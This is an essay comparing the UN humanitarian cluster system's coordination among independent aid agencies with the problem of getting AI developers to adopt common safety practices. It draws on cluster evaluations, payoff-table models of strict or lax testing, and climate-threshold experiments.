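# Coordinating AI Safety Standards Among Independent Organizations: Lessons From Humanitarian Clusters

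## The humanitarian cluster system and the organizations that build and use AI

International aid organizations have coordinated their work in emergencies through the cluster system since 2005. A cluster is a group of organizations active in one sector, such as health, shelter or logistics. One member, the lead agency, convenes the group and is accountable for how it works, but has no authority to command the others. UN agencies, charities and the Red Cross and Red Crescent societies have their own governing bodies, rules and donors, and each decides how much to take part.

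The companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and the organizations that use it face a comparable difficulty over safety. A dangerous model or a careless deployment can harm people far beyond the organization responsible, so most of them would gain from common practices for testing models, reporting incidents and limiting access. Yet they have different owners, governments and customers, and no one can order them all to keep to the same practices. Aid agencies have worked on a version of this problem for two decades, and outside evaluators have examined the results several times. Whether their experience applies to AI is debatable, but judging that requires an accurate account of what the agencies did and how well anyone has measured the results.

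### The reform of 2005

The Indian Ocean tsunami and the crisis in Darfur, in western Sudan, prompted the reform. Jan Egeland, then the Emergency Relief Coordinator, the UN's most senior humanitarian official, wrote in Forced Migration Review's *Towards a stronger humanitarian response system* that the two emergencies had compelled him to commission an independent study. The failure was clearer in Darfur. In *Inter-agency Real-time Evaluation of the Humanitarian Response to the Darfur Crisis*, Broughton, Maguire and David-Toweh (2006) judged the response delayed and inadequate, and found that nearly all the agencies had been unable to mobilize the capacity it required.

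Four consultants carried out Egeland's study between February and June 2005. *Humanitarian Response Review* (Adinolfi, Bassiouni and colleagues, 2005) reported low preparedness in general and particular weakness in water and sanitation, shelter, camp management, food and nutrition, and protection (keeping civilians safe from violence and abuse). No organization clearly saw camp management as its responsibility, and charities ended up with camp management tasks beyond their competence. In water and sanitation, agencies' declared capacity did not match their actual capacity.

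The Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC) already existed to coordinate UN and non-UN aid organizations, but it worked by consensus and its decisions were not binding, which in the consultants' view limited its authority. Within each country, coordination depended too much on the diplomatic skill of one senior UN official. *Cluster Approach Evaluation* (Stoddard, Harmer and colleagues, 2007) later attributed the gaps to the system's structure, in which many autonomous organizations each relied on voluntary contributions and no one was accountable for whether help arrived or was any good.

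The consultants proposed naming a lead organization for each sector. On 12 September 2005 the heads of the IASC's member organizations agreed to use clusters in major new emergencies, and over the following months the committee settled on nine clusters. It left out food, agriculture, education and refugees because it considered leadership in those sectors already clear. The non-UN members complained afterwards that Egeland and OCHA, the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs, had pushed the scheme through and fixed the leads before the full committee discussed them. Donor governments had no part in the original planning and became involved only as the need for money became apparent.

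### One emergency: Pakistan, October 2005

On 8 October 2005, less than four weeks after the IASC's decision, an earthquake struck northern Pakistan and India. It killed at least 73,000 people and, according to the *Review of Norwegian Earthquake Assistance to Pakistan 2005 and 2006*, left 2.8 million without shelter.

*Cluster Approach* (2025), from the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), describes how clusters are activated today. The government of the affected country has the primary responsibility for relief. If the needs exceed its capacity, the Humanitarian Coordinator, the senior UN official for the emergency, works out which clusters are needed and who should lead them, together with a country team of representatives from UN agencies and charities. The Humanitarian Coordinator then asks the Emergency Relief Coordinator to activate the clusters, and the Emergency Relief Coordinator seeks the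 endorsement of the IASC's heads. Refugees fall outside the system because UNHCR coordinates aid to them under its own mandate.

No written guidance on clusters existed when the earthquake struck. OCHA described the first six weeks in IASC's *Emerging Issues Based on Experience of Implementing the Cluster Approach* (2005). The Humanitarian Coordinator, the UN country team and a UN disaster-assessment team decided among themselves to try clusters, and within 24 hours nine existed in Islamabad. It was also clear within the first few hours that education needed a tenth. UNICEF, the UN children's fund, led water and sanitation, protection, and education. The World Food Programme led logistics, telecommunications and nutrition. The World Health Organization led health, the International Organization for Migration led shelter, UNHCR led camp management, and the UN Development Programme led early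 recovery, meaning the first steps from relief back to normal life.

Clusters in the capital handled strategy, while their counterparts in five field locations ran day-to-day operations. With ten clusters in six places, there were sixty regular meetings. The heads of the clusters met separately to settle matters that cut across sectors, such as which relief goods should get priority for cargo space. Together they drafted the flash appeal, the request for money sent to donors at the start of an emergency. OCHA supplied staff to support the whole structure. Pakistan's Federal Relief Commission organized itself into groups that matched the clusters, a joint cell pooled everyone's transport, and army battalions contributed more than 120 teams to the effort to rebuild homes before winter.

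Weaknesses appeared quickly. Within ten days several cluster coordinators had left the role, some at their own request. They knew their technical field well but could not run a meeting. Agencies kept duplicating one another's needs surveys. Four months after the earthquake, IASC's *Real-Time Evaluation of the Application of the Cluster Approach* (2006) found that most interviewees did not fully understand what the new approach implied. Few could explain the term "provider of last resort", which refers to the lead agency's duty to ensure that a critical gap is filled if no one else fills it, subject to access, security and funding.

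Accounts differ on how much the clusters contributed. OCHA concluded that they had "unambiguously resulted in efficiency gains", but it was judging a system it supports, after only six weeks. Anne Street and Gita Parihar, reporting research by the charity ActionAid in Humanitarian Practice Network's *The UN Cluster Approach in the Pakistan earthquake response*, agreed that the relief effort had worked, since the feared second wave of winter deaths never came. They credited a cooperative government and mild weather, and found it unclear how much difference the clusters had made. The real-time evaluators thought that overall success had depended on the competence of Pakistan's government and army. Pakistan is therefore good evidence that independent organizations will adopt a common structure within a day when the need is obvious and a strong government supports it, but much weaker evidence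 that the structure improved the relief.

IASC's *Guidance Note on Using the Cluster Approach to Strengthen Humanitarian Response* (2006) set out written rules a year later. It called for proposals on lead agencies within the first 24 hours of a major emergency where possible. Under these rules, a lead agency is accountable to the Humanitarian Coordinator for how its cluster works, and the Humanitarian Coordinator is accountable to the Emergency Relief Coordinator. The other members of a cluster are accountable to the lead agency only where they have specifically committed to be. The system spread on these terms to 36 countries by November 2009, and it kept its basic form until the cuts of 2025 and 2026 reduced the number of clusters.

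### Two evaluations of the whole system

When the IASC accepted the cluster approach, it also called for an external evaluation after two years. In an earlier self-assessment, IASC (2006) reported that it was reasonably clear who would mobilize logistics, protection, or water and sanitation in that year's emergency in Lebanon, whereas in Darfur the same questions had led to long discussions and delay. As the IASC conceded, nobody had set benchmarks for success before the roll-out began, so later evaluators had to devise their own.

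For the 2007 evaluation, Stoddard and colleagues studied four countries: Chad, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), Somalia and Uganda. They also covered sudden disasters, including the Pakistan earthquake, through documents and remote interviews. They consulted more than 400 people and collected 334 responses to an online survey. The clearest gains were in addressing gaps in services, where 68% of survey respondents saw an improvement over settings without clusters. Most lead agencies could also give examples. In northern Uganda, the protection cluster noticed that organizations were running duplicate programs in one region, and after discussion one of them agreed to move its program to an area that lacked coverage. The team observed no increase in accountability. It concluded that the benefits of the cluster approach exceeded the costs and drawbacks, and that the approach had "begun,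 slowly, to add value".

The second evaluation, three years later, was meant to examine outcomes, whereas the first had looked mainly at process. *Cluster Approach Evaluation 2 Synthesis Report* (Steets, Grünewald et al., 2010) covers Chad, the DRC, Haiti, Myanmar, the occupied Palestinian territory and Uganda. The eight evaluators applied the same 19 indicators in all six places and held group discussions with people affected by the crises. The indicators rated each cluster from worse to better without measuring the distance between ratings, so the team could not add up scores across countries and instead looked for recurring strengths and weaknesses.

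The team found more predictable leadership, less duplication, closer partnership among international organizations, and better coverage of some needs that agencies had tended to neglect, such as child protection. But clusters largely excluded national and local organizations and in several cases weakened them. Many coordinators had too little time or training for the job, and coordination between clusters was mostly ineffective. The evaluators concluded that the benefits "already slightly outweigh" the costs and shortcomings. This is a judgment, because there is no common unit for comparing effects as different as a better-run nutrition program and a weakened local charity.

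The financial cost, at least, was small. Global appeals had raised over $57 million for such things as training, stockpiles and guidelines, and coordination cost several million dollars a year in each country with active clusters. Each of these came to less than 1% of total aid. The global appeals averaged 0.74%, and the money raised for coordination within a country was around 0.6% in the DRC and the occupied Palestinian territory, for example. These figures exclude the value of the time that members' staff spent in meetings. Steets and colleagues added that donors and agencies pay the direct costs of coordinating, while the people in the disaster suffer when coordination fails.

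Neither team could establish what would have happened without clusters. All six cases in the 2010 evaluation had them, and an inter-agency committee had picked the six in advance. The evaluators tried to compensate by looking for crisis regions within those countries where no clusters were active, but information on conditions before the reform was hard to find, and they stated that they could not measure impact. Because staff turn over quickly in emergencies, many of the people the 2007 team interviewed in the field were too new to compare clusters with what came before, so the team gave more weight to those who had been there since before the change. Some of its evidence may also make the clusters look better than they were. Outside the capital of the DRC, the team saw clusters only in South Kivu, where by most accounts they worked well, because it had dropped a second region for lack of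 time. It covered Somalia from Nairobi and by telephone, and it interviewed no recipients of aid anywhere.

Both evaluations were also, in a sense, the humanitarian system's evaluations of itself. The IASC commissioned them, OCHA managed them, and representatives of the aid organizations sat on the steering groups. The evaluators came from independent research institutes and reported much that was unflattering to lead agencies, so there is little sign that the sponsors softened the criticism. The sponsors more likely influenced the choice of countries and the scope of the evaluations. The evaluators were asked how well clusters worked and how to improve them, and hardly at all whether another arrangement would have done better.

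Academic research does little to fill this gap. Akl, El-Jardali and colleagues (2015), in *Effectiveness of Mechanisms and Models of Coordination between Organizations, Agencies and Bodies*, searched for studies of how coordination affects health services in humanitarian crises. They found four eligible studies among 14,309 citations. Only one of the four assessed a formally defined model of coordination, the cluster approach, as the same group noted in *Coordinating the Provision of Health Services in Humanitarian Crises*. The results tended to favor the cluster approach and suggested that it improved access to care, but the reviewers rated the evidence as very low in quality.

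Two separate teams, working three years apart and in partly different countries, both reported stronger leadership, weak accountability to the Humanitarian Coordinator and little place for local organizations, so these patterns are probably real. The conclusion that clusters are worth having on balance is less certain, because it depends on how the evaluators weighed benefits and drawbacks that are hard to compare, and they said the margin was narrow.

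### The organizations on the AI side

AI has no official list of sectors or members. As of late 2026, five kinds of organization matter most for safety practices.

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train models at or near the highest current capability. They answer first to their boards and investors. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, while Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary listed company. Each of the three writes, publishes and can revise its own frontier safety policy, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them.

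Other developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France, release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. These developers also answer to owners and national laws, but they lose most of their control over a model once they release it. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Deployers are far more numerous. They include banks, ministries, hospitals that use a model to summarize patient records, and small software companies that build products on someone else's model. They answer to their customers and to the regulators of their field, who may know medicine or credit well but know less about AI. Those that buy access from a developer must also accept its terms of use. A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines may have no dealings with the developer.

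Government institutes test models and study their risks. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, is part of a government department and answers to ministers. It is not a regulator, and it sees models before release because developers agree to show them. Evaluators outside government, such as METR and Apollo Research, do similar testing. They have their own boards and funders, and they rely on developers for access to models.

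The law reaches many of these organizations. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever those companies are based, and any government can give orders to firms on its own territory. But no single authority covers all of these organizations, and they do not all report to one official, even in the limited way that lead agencies report to a Humanitarian Coordinator.

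## Conflicting mandates and what coordination can settle

No authority can impose a common practice on all aid agencies or all AI developers, so they have to agree on one. How hard that is depends on what they disagree about. Sometimes they all want a common format and differ only over which one to use. Two charities that hand out food parcels in the same district gain from using the same parcel, even if each prefers its own. In other cases they agree on the practice, but each doubts that the others will keep to it and would be at a disadvantage if it did so alone. They may also disagree about goals. An organization that considers a practice contrary to its purpose will refuse it even if it is sure everyone else would comply.

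Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, classes standard-setting as a coordination game, in which the parties mainly need to pick the same option. It classes adopting safe practices as a "stag hunt", in which cooperating is best for each party if the others do too. It classes races to build more capable systems as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do.

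Organizations often disagree about goals because they have different mandates, the purposes that charters, laws, owners or funders require them to serve. The people who attend coordination meetings usually cannot change those mandates.

### What the clusters settled and what they could not

Clusters were most successful at agreeing on standard formats for aid. Steets and colleagues found that clusters had agreed on the contents of food parcels in Uganda, and on pay for cash-for-work or food-for-work programs, which employ local people on relief projects, in Uganda, Haiti and Myanmar. Clusters in the DRC agreed on a standard set of non-food relief goods and analyzed food shortages jointly. In Chad they agreed on starter kits for farmers and a common approach to child protection. No agency's mandate specifies what a farmer's starter kit should contain, so each could compromise easily. On most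 other matters, the clusters let members keep their own methods, which left room for experiment.

In the same two countries, the DRC and Chad, the clusters failed to settle who should receive aid. UNHCR favored assistance based on status, which meant that people qualified if the conflict had displaced them within their own country. Most other organizations based assistance on need or vulnerability. If a displaced family moved in with a local family that was just as poor, a status-based program would help only the displaced family, while a needs-based program would consider both.

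GPPi / Groupe URD (2014), the research institutes behind the evaluation, described the dispute in their country study of the DRC. In the eastern province of North Kivu, UNHCR and the other agencies debated whether status was still the right test in a years-long conflict, since host communities can become more vulnerable than the displaced people they take in. The consequences of this dispute dominated a coordination meeting that the evaluators attended. The province could not resolve the matter alone and received no guidance from the national level. According to Steets and colleagues, the dispute undermined attempts to write common strategies, and the global clusters had not taken it up either.

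UNHCR had recognized the underlying difficulty in an evaluation of its own work in the clusters. It had to determine which people were of concern to it as an agency while also defining a target population for all cluster members. A lead agency with its own mandate therefore has two roles, and the people it is responsible for can differ between them.

After the evaluators left the DRC, UNHCR and UNICEF agreed to harmonize their policies. They drew up a letter of intent and a decision tree, which GPPi / Groupe URD thought might make their work more complementary. The agencies kept their separate approaches and looked for ways to fit them together. They worked this out directly with each other, as organizations able to change their own policies, rather than through a cluster vote or ruling. Whether it improved aid in North Kivu is unknown.

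A dispute over format can also hide a conflict of interest. For example, agencies kept running their own needs surveys partly because they used the results to raise money.

### How much trust a strict practice requires

Suppose two AI developers each choose whether to test a model thoroughly before release (strict) or not (lax). The numbers below are invented and show what the developer choosing the row receives.

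| | Other developer strict | Other developer lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | 4 | 0 |
| **Lax** | 3 | 2 |

Both developers do best if both are strict, in which case each gets 4. A developer that is strict alone loses its customers to the other and gets 0. A lax developer gets 3 if the other is strict and 2 if the other is lax. If *p* is the probability that the other developer is strict, being strict yields 4*p* on average, and being lax yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Being strict is therefore better only if *p* is greater than 2/3. Two developers who both want strict testing may still both end up lax if each is only 60% sure that the other will be strict.

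The trust required rises steeply with the number of developers. Suppose there are six, and the benefit of strictness depends on all of them, perhaps because a single dangerous release would harm everyone. For strictness to be the better choice, each developer must believe with a probability above 2/3 that all five others will be strict. If it treats their choices as independent and trusts them equally, it must trust each one at about 92%, since 0.92⁵ is roughly 2/3. Even at 90%, the chance that all five comply is only 59%, and being lax is the better choice. If the arrangement could survive one holdout and the payoffs stayed the same, about 77% trust in each would be enough. But the payoffs might change, because every developer would then want to be the holdout.

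In these cases, information from inspections, shared test results or a record of kept promises can raise *p* above the threshold, and strictness then sustains itself.

If the payoff for being lax alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first company to release a model captures most of the market, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Being lax then yields 5 rather than 4 if the other developer is strict, and 2 rather than 0 if the other is lax. Trust no longer helps, because a developer that is certain its rival will be strict still gains by being lax. Only different payoffs can change the outcome. If a regulator or a group of large customers imposed a penalty of 2 on any lax developer, being lax would yield 3 or 0, compared with 4 or 0 for being strict. Being strict would then be the better choice whenever there was any chance of the other developer being strict.

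The problem is different again when developers disagree about goals. If one developer assigns a value of 2 to both developers being lax and only 1 to both being strict, the two share no goal that trust or a fine on cheating would help them reach. They can bargain, or one can compel the other.

### When no one knows where the danger begins

Both developers in this example know what each outcome is worth, but real developers do not know how much laxity would cause a disaster. Economists have studied this kind of ignorance in experiments about climate change, and it alone can turn a problem of trust into a prisoner's dilemma.

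Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and had them play a game for real money in groups of ten, without mentioning the climate to them. Each player could buy chips for a common pot, up to ten at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pot paid each member €0.05. If the pot fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

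With the threshold at exactly 150 chips, a fair share was 15 chips and cost €6. If everyone paid it, each player finished with €32.50, against €16 if nobody bought any chips. A player who bought nothing while the other nine paid their share would have pushed the group below the threshold and finished with €22.75. Nobody gained by cheating, so the players needed only to trust one another, and eight of the ten groups reached the threshold. Another ten groups had the same threshold, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten reached it.

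In the remaining twenty groups, the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, and a computerized wheel picked the point after the players had paid. All twenty groups lost. They proposed higher targets than the other groups had, about 166 chips on average, but bought fewer than half that number because a chip was worth less to its buyer than the €1 it cost. Between 100 and 200 chips, each further chip reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This was worth 15 cents to the buyer, who stood to lose €15 and also received 5 cents from the pot for each chip. The same chip was worth €2 to the group as a whole.

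Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then varied the width of the range in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, with 100 students in each condition. Their model predicted that cooperation would hold only if the range was narrower than about 16 chips.

| Where the threshold could lie | Groups (of 10) certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
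|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

The results in the first and last rows match those of 2012 so closely that they probably come from the same students. The three middle rows are new and show how little uncertainty it takes for pledges to lose their value.

The effect is weaker when people meet repeatedly. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which 240 people in Western Australia played in groups of six over ten rounds and could see what the others had paid so far. Groups that knew the threshold had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss on average, and groups that knew only a very wide range had a 42% chance. A warning halfway through that narrowed the range to within 10%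 of its midpoint raised the chance to 61%, although this difference was not statistically significant with ten groups per condition. A vaguer warning, to within 30%, did not raise it. Developers also deal with one another repeatedly and can watch one another's releases, so this weaker effect is probably the better guide to their behavior.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies the 2012 experiment to AI companies, which hold different beliefs about where unacceptable risk begins and cannot see how others would respond to it. The comparison is useful, but Mengesha writes that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg found this only for the location. Developers can therefore disagree about how bad a disaster would be and still cooperate, provided they know fairly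 precisely what would cause it. Current tests of dangerous capabilities do not provide that knowledge. AI developers also disagree about whether a threshold exists and whether crossing it would harm all of them, which the students in the experiment did not have to argue about.

Barrett and Dannenberg recommended treaties that change countries' incentives, because fear of an uncertain threshold deters too little. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. The MARPOL treaty on pollution from ships relied on a technical standard for oil tankers that became more worthwhile to each country as others adopted it. A common format can therefore have some of the effect of a penalty if those who don't use it lose business.

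### Formats, pace, rivalry and open weights

AI companies' disagreements over test formats are mostly easy to settle. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each grade dangerous capabilities on their own scale, and each would presumably like the others to adopt it. But any shared scale would make their results easier to compare, and a company would gain little by abandoning it later. Agreement is harder when a test makes one company's models look better than they are, because the dispute is then over advantage, as it was with the agencies' surveys.

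The pace of release seems to be a problem of trust, and developers describe it that way. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier developers wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that refusing would show their appeal was a bid for favorable regulation.

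Neither the endorsements nor a refusal would prove much. A company might endorse a slower pace because it wanted everyone to slow down or because it hoped to race ahead while its rivals slowed. A sincere company might also turn down Sacks's dare, because being strict alone is the worst outcome for it. Sacrifices that a company makes before the others do are better evidence. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access whether or not others did the same, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. Such access is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, but it lets others check what a company is doing, which is necessary for a slowdown that depends on trust. Amodei has also turned to law, which can change companies' incentives. *On Dario's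 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published in December, reviews his second essay on the subject, which proposes principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

Rivalry between nations combines all three disagreements. Amodei ranked possible agreements with China and other authoritarian governments by difficulty. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible, joint testing of models before release was harder, and a speed limit on self-improvement was harder still. The order makes sense, because almost every government loses if anyone can make biological weapons, while a speed limit affects which country leads. Berkowitz quotes Amodei's warning that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, or else "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead".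 If a government wants superiority itself, one side's gain is the other's loss, and better verification would not lead them to agree.

Some researchers think governments misjudge this rivalry. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) presents a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt, because the race is so dangerous that each state would do better by cooperating if the other did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with a payoff table in which the value of mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5 once the benefits of cooperation are included. As in the example of the two developers, changing one number changes the game, and nobody measured that number in either case.

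Developers' positions on safety depend heavily on their beliefs about risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which unsafe development earns each player more in every round. Over a whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 units from the prize and earnings combined. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68, before accounting for the risk of losing everything. Mutual safety is therefore better only if that risk exceeds about 13%. Two developers with the same goals will disagree about safety if one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 30%. Evidence can settle this kind of dispute, but not a conflict of mandates.

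The dispute over open-weight models is the closest AI parallel to the one in North Kivu. A developer whose purpose or business is to let anyone run its models would give up that purpose by agreeing to keep the most capable ones closed, even if every other developer did the same. Such a rule would also need nearly every developer to comply, because no one can recall a released model. The agreement between UNHCR and UNICEF suggests a modest way forward. Developers that will never agree on the principle of openness could still agree on which test results should delay a release and what each developer would do then.

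### The argument that AI meets every condition for failure

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, argues that cooperation on AI faces a trap built into its structure. The argument rests on five conditions:

1. Several independent actors make the decisions, and none can solve the problem alone.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and those who seek an advantage harm the others.
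3. Seeking an advantage pays each actor more, whatever the others do. Game theorists call this dominance.
4. Every actor would be better off if all showed restraint than if none did.
5. Structural barriers, such as the lack of a central authority or of any way to check compliance, prevent enforcement.

Dasdan proves that if all five conditions hold, the only stable outcome is that everyone seeks an advantage, and that this persists until the structure changes radically. The first part of this result is a many-player prisoner's dilemma, and it is correct. The second part follows almost by definition, since the fifth condition rules out enforcement. Whether AI meets the conditions remains open. It plainly meets the first and roughly meets the second, although real developers can choose among many speeds.

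The weakest part of Dasdan's argument is the claim of dominance, that a company does better by accelerating whatever its competitors do. He supports it with two cases. If competitors hold back, a company gains a decisive lead by accelerating, and if they accelerate, it must do so too or become obsolete. The second case is equally true of a stag hunt, in which being strict alone is also the worst outcome, so dominance depends on the first. But Dasdan's defense of the fourth condition undermines the first case. He argues there that even a likely winner should prefer restraint, because the winner would probably deploy an unsafe system, which makes the expected value of winning negative. If so, accelerating while others hold back is a mistake, and dominance fails. Dasdan could reply that a company with no one close behind it has time to be careful, but it would then have much less reason to race.

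Dasdan's treatment of bank runs raises the same doubt. He counts them among the cases that meet all five conditions, yet in his own description a depositor gains by withdrawing "if others might withdraw". A depositor who is sure that the others will stay has no reason to leave, so this is a problem of trust. Deposit insurance solves it by removing the fear that others will withdraw. Dasdan accepts that without dominance, universal restraint can be stable and failure is not inevitable. Failure is still possible, as actual bank runs show.

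The fourth condition holds only if the decision-makers take catastrophic risk seriously, an assumption Dasdan calls the more tenuous part of his case. He argues that even if they don't, a race would waste money on duplicated research and bidding wars for staff, though this is a much weaker reason to coordinate than catastrophic risk.

On enforcement, Dasdan lists "verification impossibility" among the barriers, but his explanation claims only that checking software is extremely difficult. The difference matters because cooperation can last even in a prisoner's dilemma if the parties meet again and can detect cheating. In the example where being lax alone yields 5, a developer that cheats gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in every later round if its rival responds by staying lax for good. Cheating then leaves the developer no better off as long as it values each round at least a third as much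 as the one before. This reasoning fails if a single lead could end the contest for good, or if no one notices the cheating. Evaluators with employee-like access make cheating easier to notice at the companies that admit them, but they cannot detect a covert training run at a company or government that keeps them out.

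## Lead agencies that cannot give orders

Someone has to bring the parties to an agreement together, draft the text and notice what it leaves out. In a cluster, the lead agency does this. It usually runs its own relief programs in the sector, but it also answers for the sector as a whole. Stoddard and colleagues saw this responsibility for everyone's work as the main difference between clusters and earlier forms of coordination.

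A lead agency can ask members to act, but it cannot order them to as a commander would, or write binding rules and punish those who break them as a regulator would. It does have to answer for villages that get no water, unlike a secretariat, which circulates minutes and keeps contact lists, as OCHA does for the clusters. A lead agency also often has money that the members want, which can give it more power over them than its title does.

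The lead agency holds the role, but one person, the cluster coordinator, does most of the work. WHO's *Health Cluster*, a page of its emergency manual, describes the coordinator as the neutral representative of the whole cluster. Terms of reference from the IASC (2010) recommend a full-time coordinator with no program duties when the workload is heavy, such as after a sudden disaster, partly to avoid the appearance of bias toward the lead agency. But even a full-time coordinator usually works for the lead agency and will probably need its goodwill to get the next posting.

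### What a lead agency does

A lead agency's most visible task is convening meetings. In Uganda, the clusters held all their meetings in the capital during one week of each month, which left members time to travel to the field. In Somalia, the health sector alone had nine meetings, and Stoddard and colleagues found that such duplication reduced attendance.

The lead agency also guides the members as they agree on a strategy for the sector and prepare their part of the joint appeal to donors. Where a strategy existed, newly arrived organizations could fit into it quickly, and several lead agencies said they had steered newcomers to neglected areas. They could do so only because they had looked for gaps across the whole sector. During droughts in Somalia, for example, UNICEF saw that its water and sanitation work did not reach far enough and recruited more local charities. The last-resort duty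 applies if such efforts fail.

Finally, a lead agency speaks for the sector. A government can easily punish one charity for a critical report, but it has more trouble singling out an author when a whole cluster complains. According to Stoddard and colleagues, such joint advocacy helped even Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity that keeps its distance from the cluster system, when it faced expulsion from a district in northern Uganda.

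Lead agencies have to rely on persuasion. The most effective coordinators in the 2007 evaluation guided discussion instead of issuing directions, but they were also senior enough in their own agencies to settle disputes. Steets and colleagues noticed that a strongly hierarchical agency may find it easier to make its staff take the lead role seriously, but may be worse at the role because it is used to giving orders.

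### Predictable leadership and reluctant managers

Leadership became more predictable under the clusters because most agencies accepted the lead role and paid for coordinators. Governments and newly arrived charities then knew whom to approach.

The role also changed the agencies that took it on. Before the reform, UNHCR had no presence in south and central Somalia, but by 2007 it had a network of more than 30 national partners there monitoring threats to civilians and tracking people fleeing their homes. UNHCR and its partners told the evaluators that it would have had far less capacity without the clusters. An organization may therefore grow into a lead role if the appointment pushes it to hire and learn, although UNHCR's own evaluation in Uganda found that its first staff there were too junior and left too soon.

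Support was weaker within the agencies. Steets and colleagues found that the job descriptions of country representatives usually left out cluster duties. Many representatives had a background in long-term development and knew little about the clusters, and managers often resented the time their staff spent on coordination. This is understandable, because a manager who gives up a good employee to coordinate a cluster loses that person's work, while most of the benefit goes to other organizations.

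This helps explain why so many coordinators lacked time or training. Some were also too junior. In Myanmar, some clusters changed coordinators every few weeks and lost information each time. Some clusters, including early recovery in Uganda and agriculture and nutrition in Haiti, met irregularly or not at all. Agencies tended to place full-time coordinators in capitals, although most of the practical coordination work was in the provinces.

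More recent figures suggest that the shortage of dedicated coordinators has persisted beyond the clusters' early years. Humanitarian Action, a UN website on relief planning, reports that dedicated coordinator capacity below the national level fell from 31% to 25%, and that 61% of coordinators at that level had a second role. In a December 2025 statement on ReliefWeb, OCHA's information service, the global cluster leads warned that budget cuts were leading to more double roles, short deployments and downgraded posts. The shortage has continued despite training courses, handbooks and repeated criticism, most likely because the agency that provides coordination still bears the cost.

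### How competence and money affect trust

Stoddard and colleagues called it a "persistent fallacy" that an agency can coordinate well in a place where it does little work of its own. Without local staff and programs, it lacks the knowledge to judge members' plans and the standing to settle their disputes. Steets and colleagues found that charities by then broadly supported UN leadership, but did so less often where the lead agency was outside its main field of competence or absent from the area. Some clusters mostly gathered information for lead agencies whose staff could not travel to the field for security reasons, so members did the reporting and got little in return.

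Yet the agencies with the strongest presence often also pay the other members. Many UN agencies deliver much of their aid by funding charities. Steets and colleagues found that clusters in several places consisted mainly of the lead agency's own contractors, especially clusters led by the World Food Programme, UNHCR and sometimes UNICEF. A charity that depends on the lead agency for its next contract has good reason not to voice criticism.

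Slow payment made these relationships worse. The 2007 team heard of several cases in which emergency money took six months or more to pass from a UN agency to a charity. Meanwhile, donors were putting more money into common funds and giving a smaller share directly to charities. But the team also found that some agencies known for treating charities as subcontractors had begun consulting them more as cluster leads, so the role can improve an agency's behavior even when its contracts stay the same.

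Clusters in the DRC at first helped decide which projects received grants from a common fund. This gave them the means to carry out their plans, but it also damaged relations among their members. Organizations traded support for one another's projects, and the quality of the winning projects sometimes fell. Under a later system, the clusters set priorities and criteria but no longer chose the projects. Steets and colleagues did not measure how much this change helped, but they concluded from all their cases that problems were frequent where clusters and lead agencies took part directly in funding decisions.

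Political ties can damage trust. The International Committee of the Red Cross left Haiti's protection cluster because of the cluster's link to the UN peacekeeping mission. The committee depends on all sides in a conflict seeing it as neutral.

Coordination fails in these cases because the lead organization has a conflict of interest. It competes with, funds or supplies the members it leads. Members cannot tell whether its proposals serve the sector or itself, so they withhold information and criticism, or they leave. Without frank input from members, the lead cannot plan for the sector.

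### Sharing the role

One remedy is to divide the lead role between organizations with different interests. IASC rules allowed any member to lead a cluster, but in 2007 UN agencies and the International Organization for Migration led almost all of them, both globally and nationally. The main exceptions were education, which UNICEF shared with the charity Save the Children, and shelter after natural disasters, where the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation acted as convener. By 2024, according to Humanitarian Action's *Cluster coordination at national level*, UN bodies held 53% of all lead, co-lead and co-chair positions, international charities 25%, governments 12%, and national and local charities 7%.

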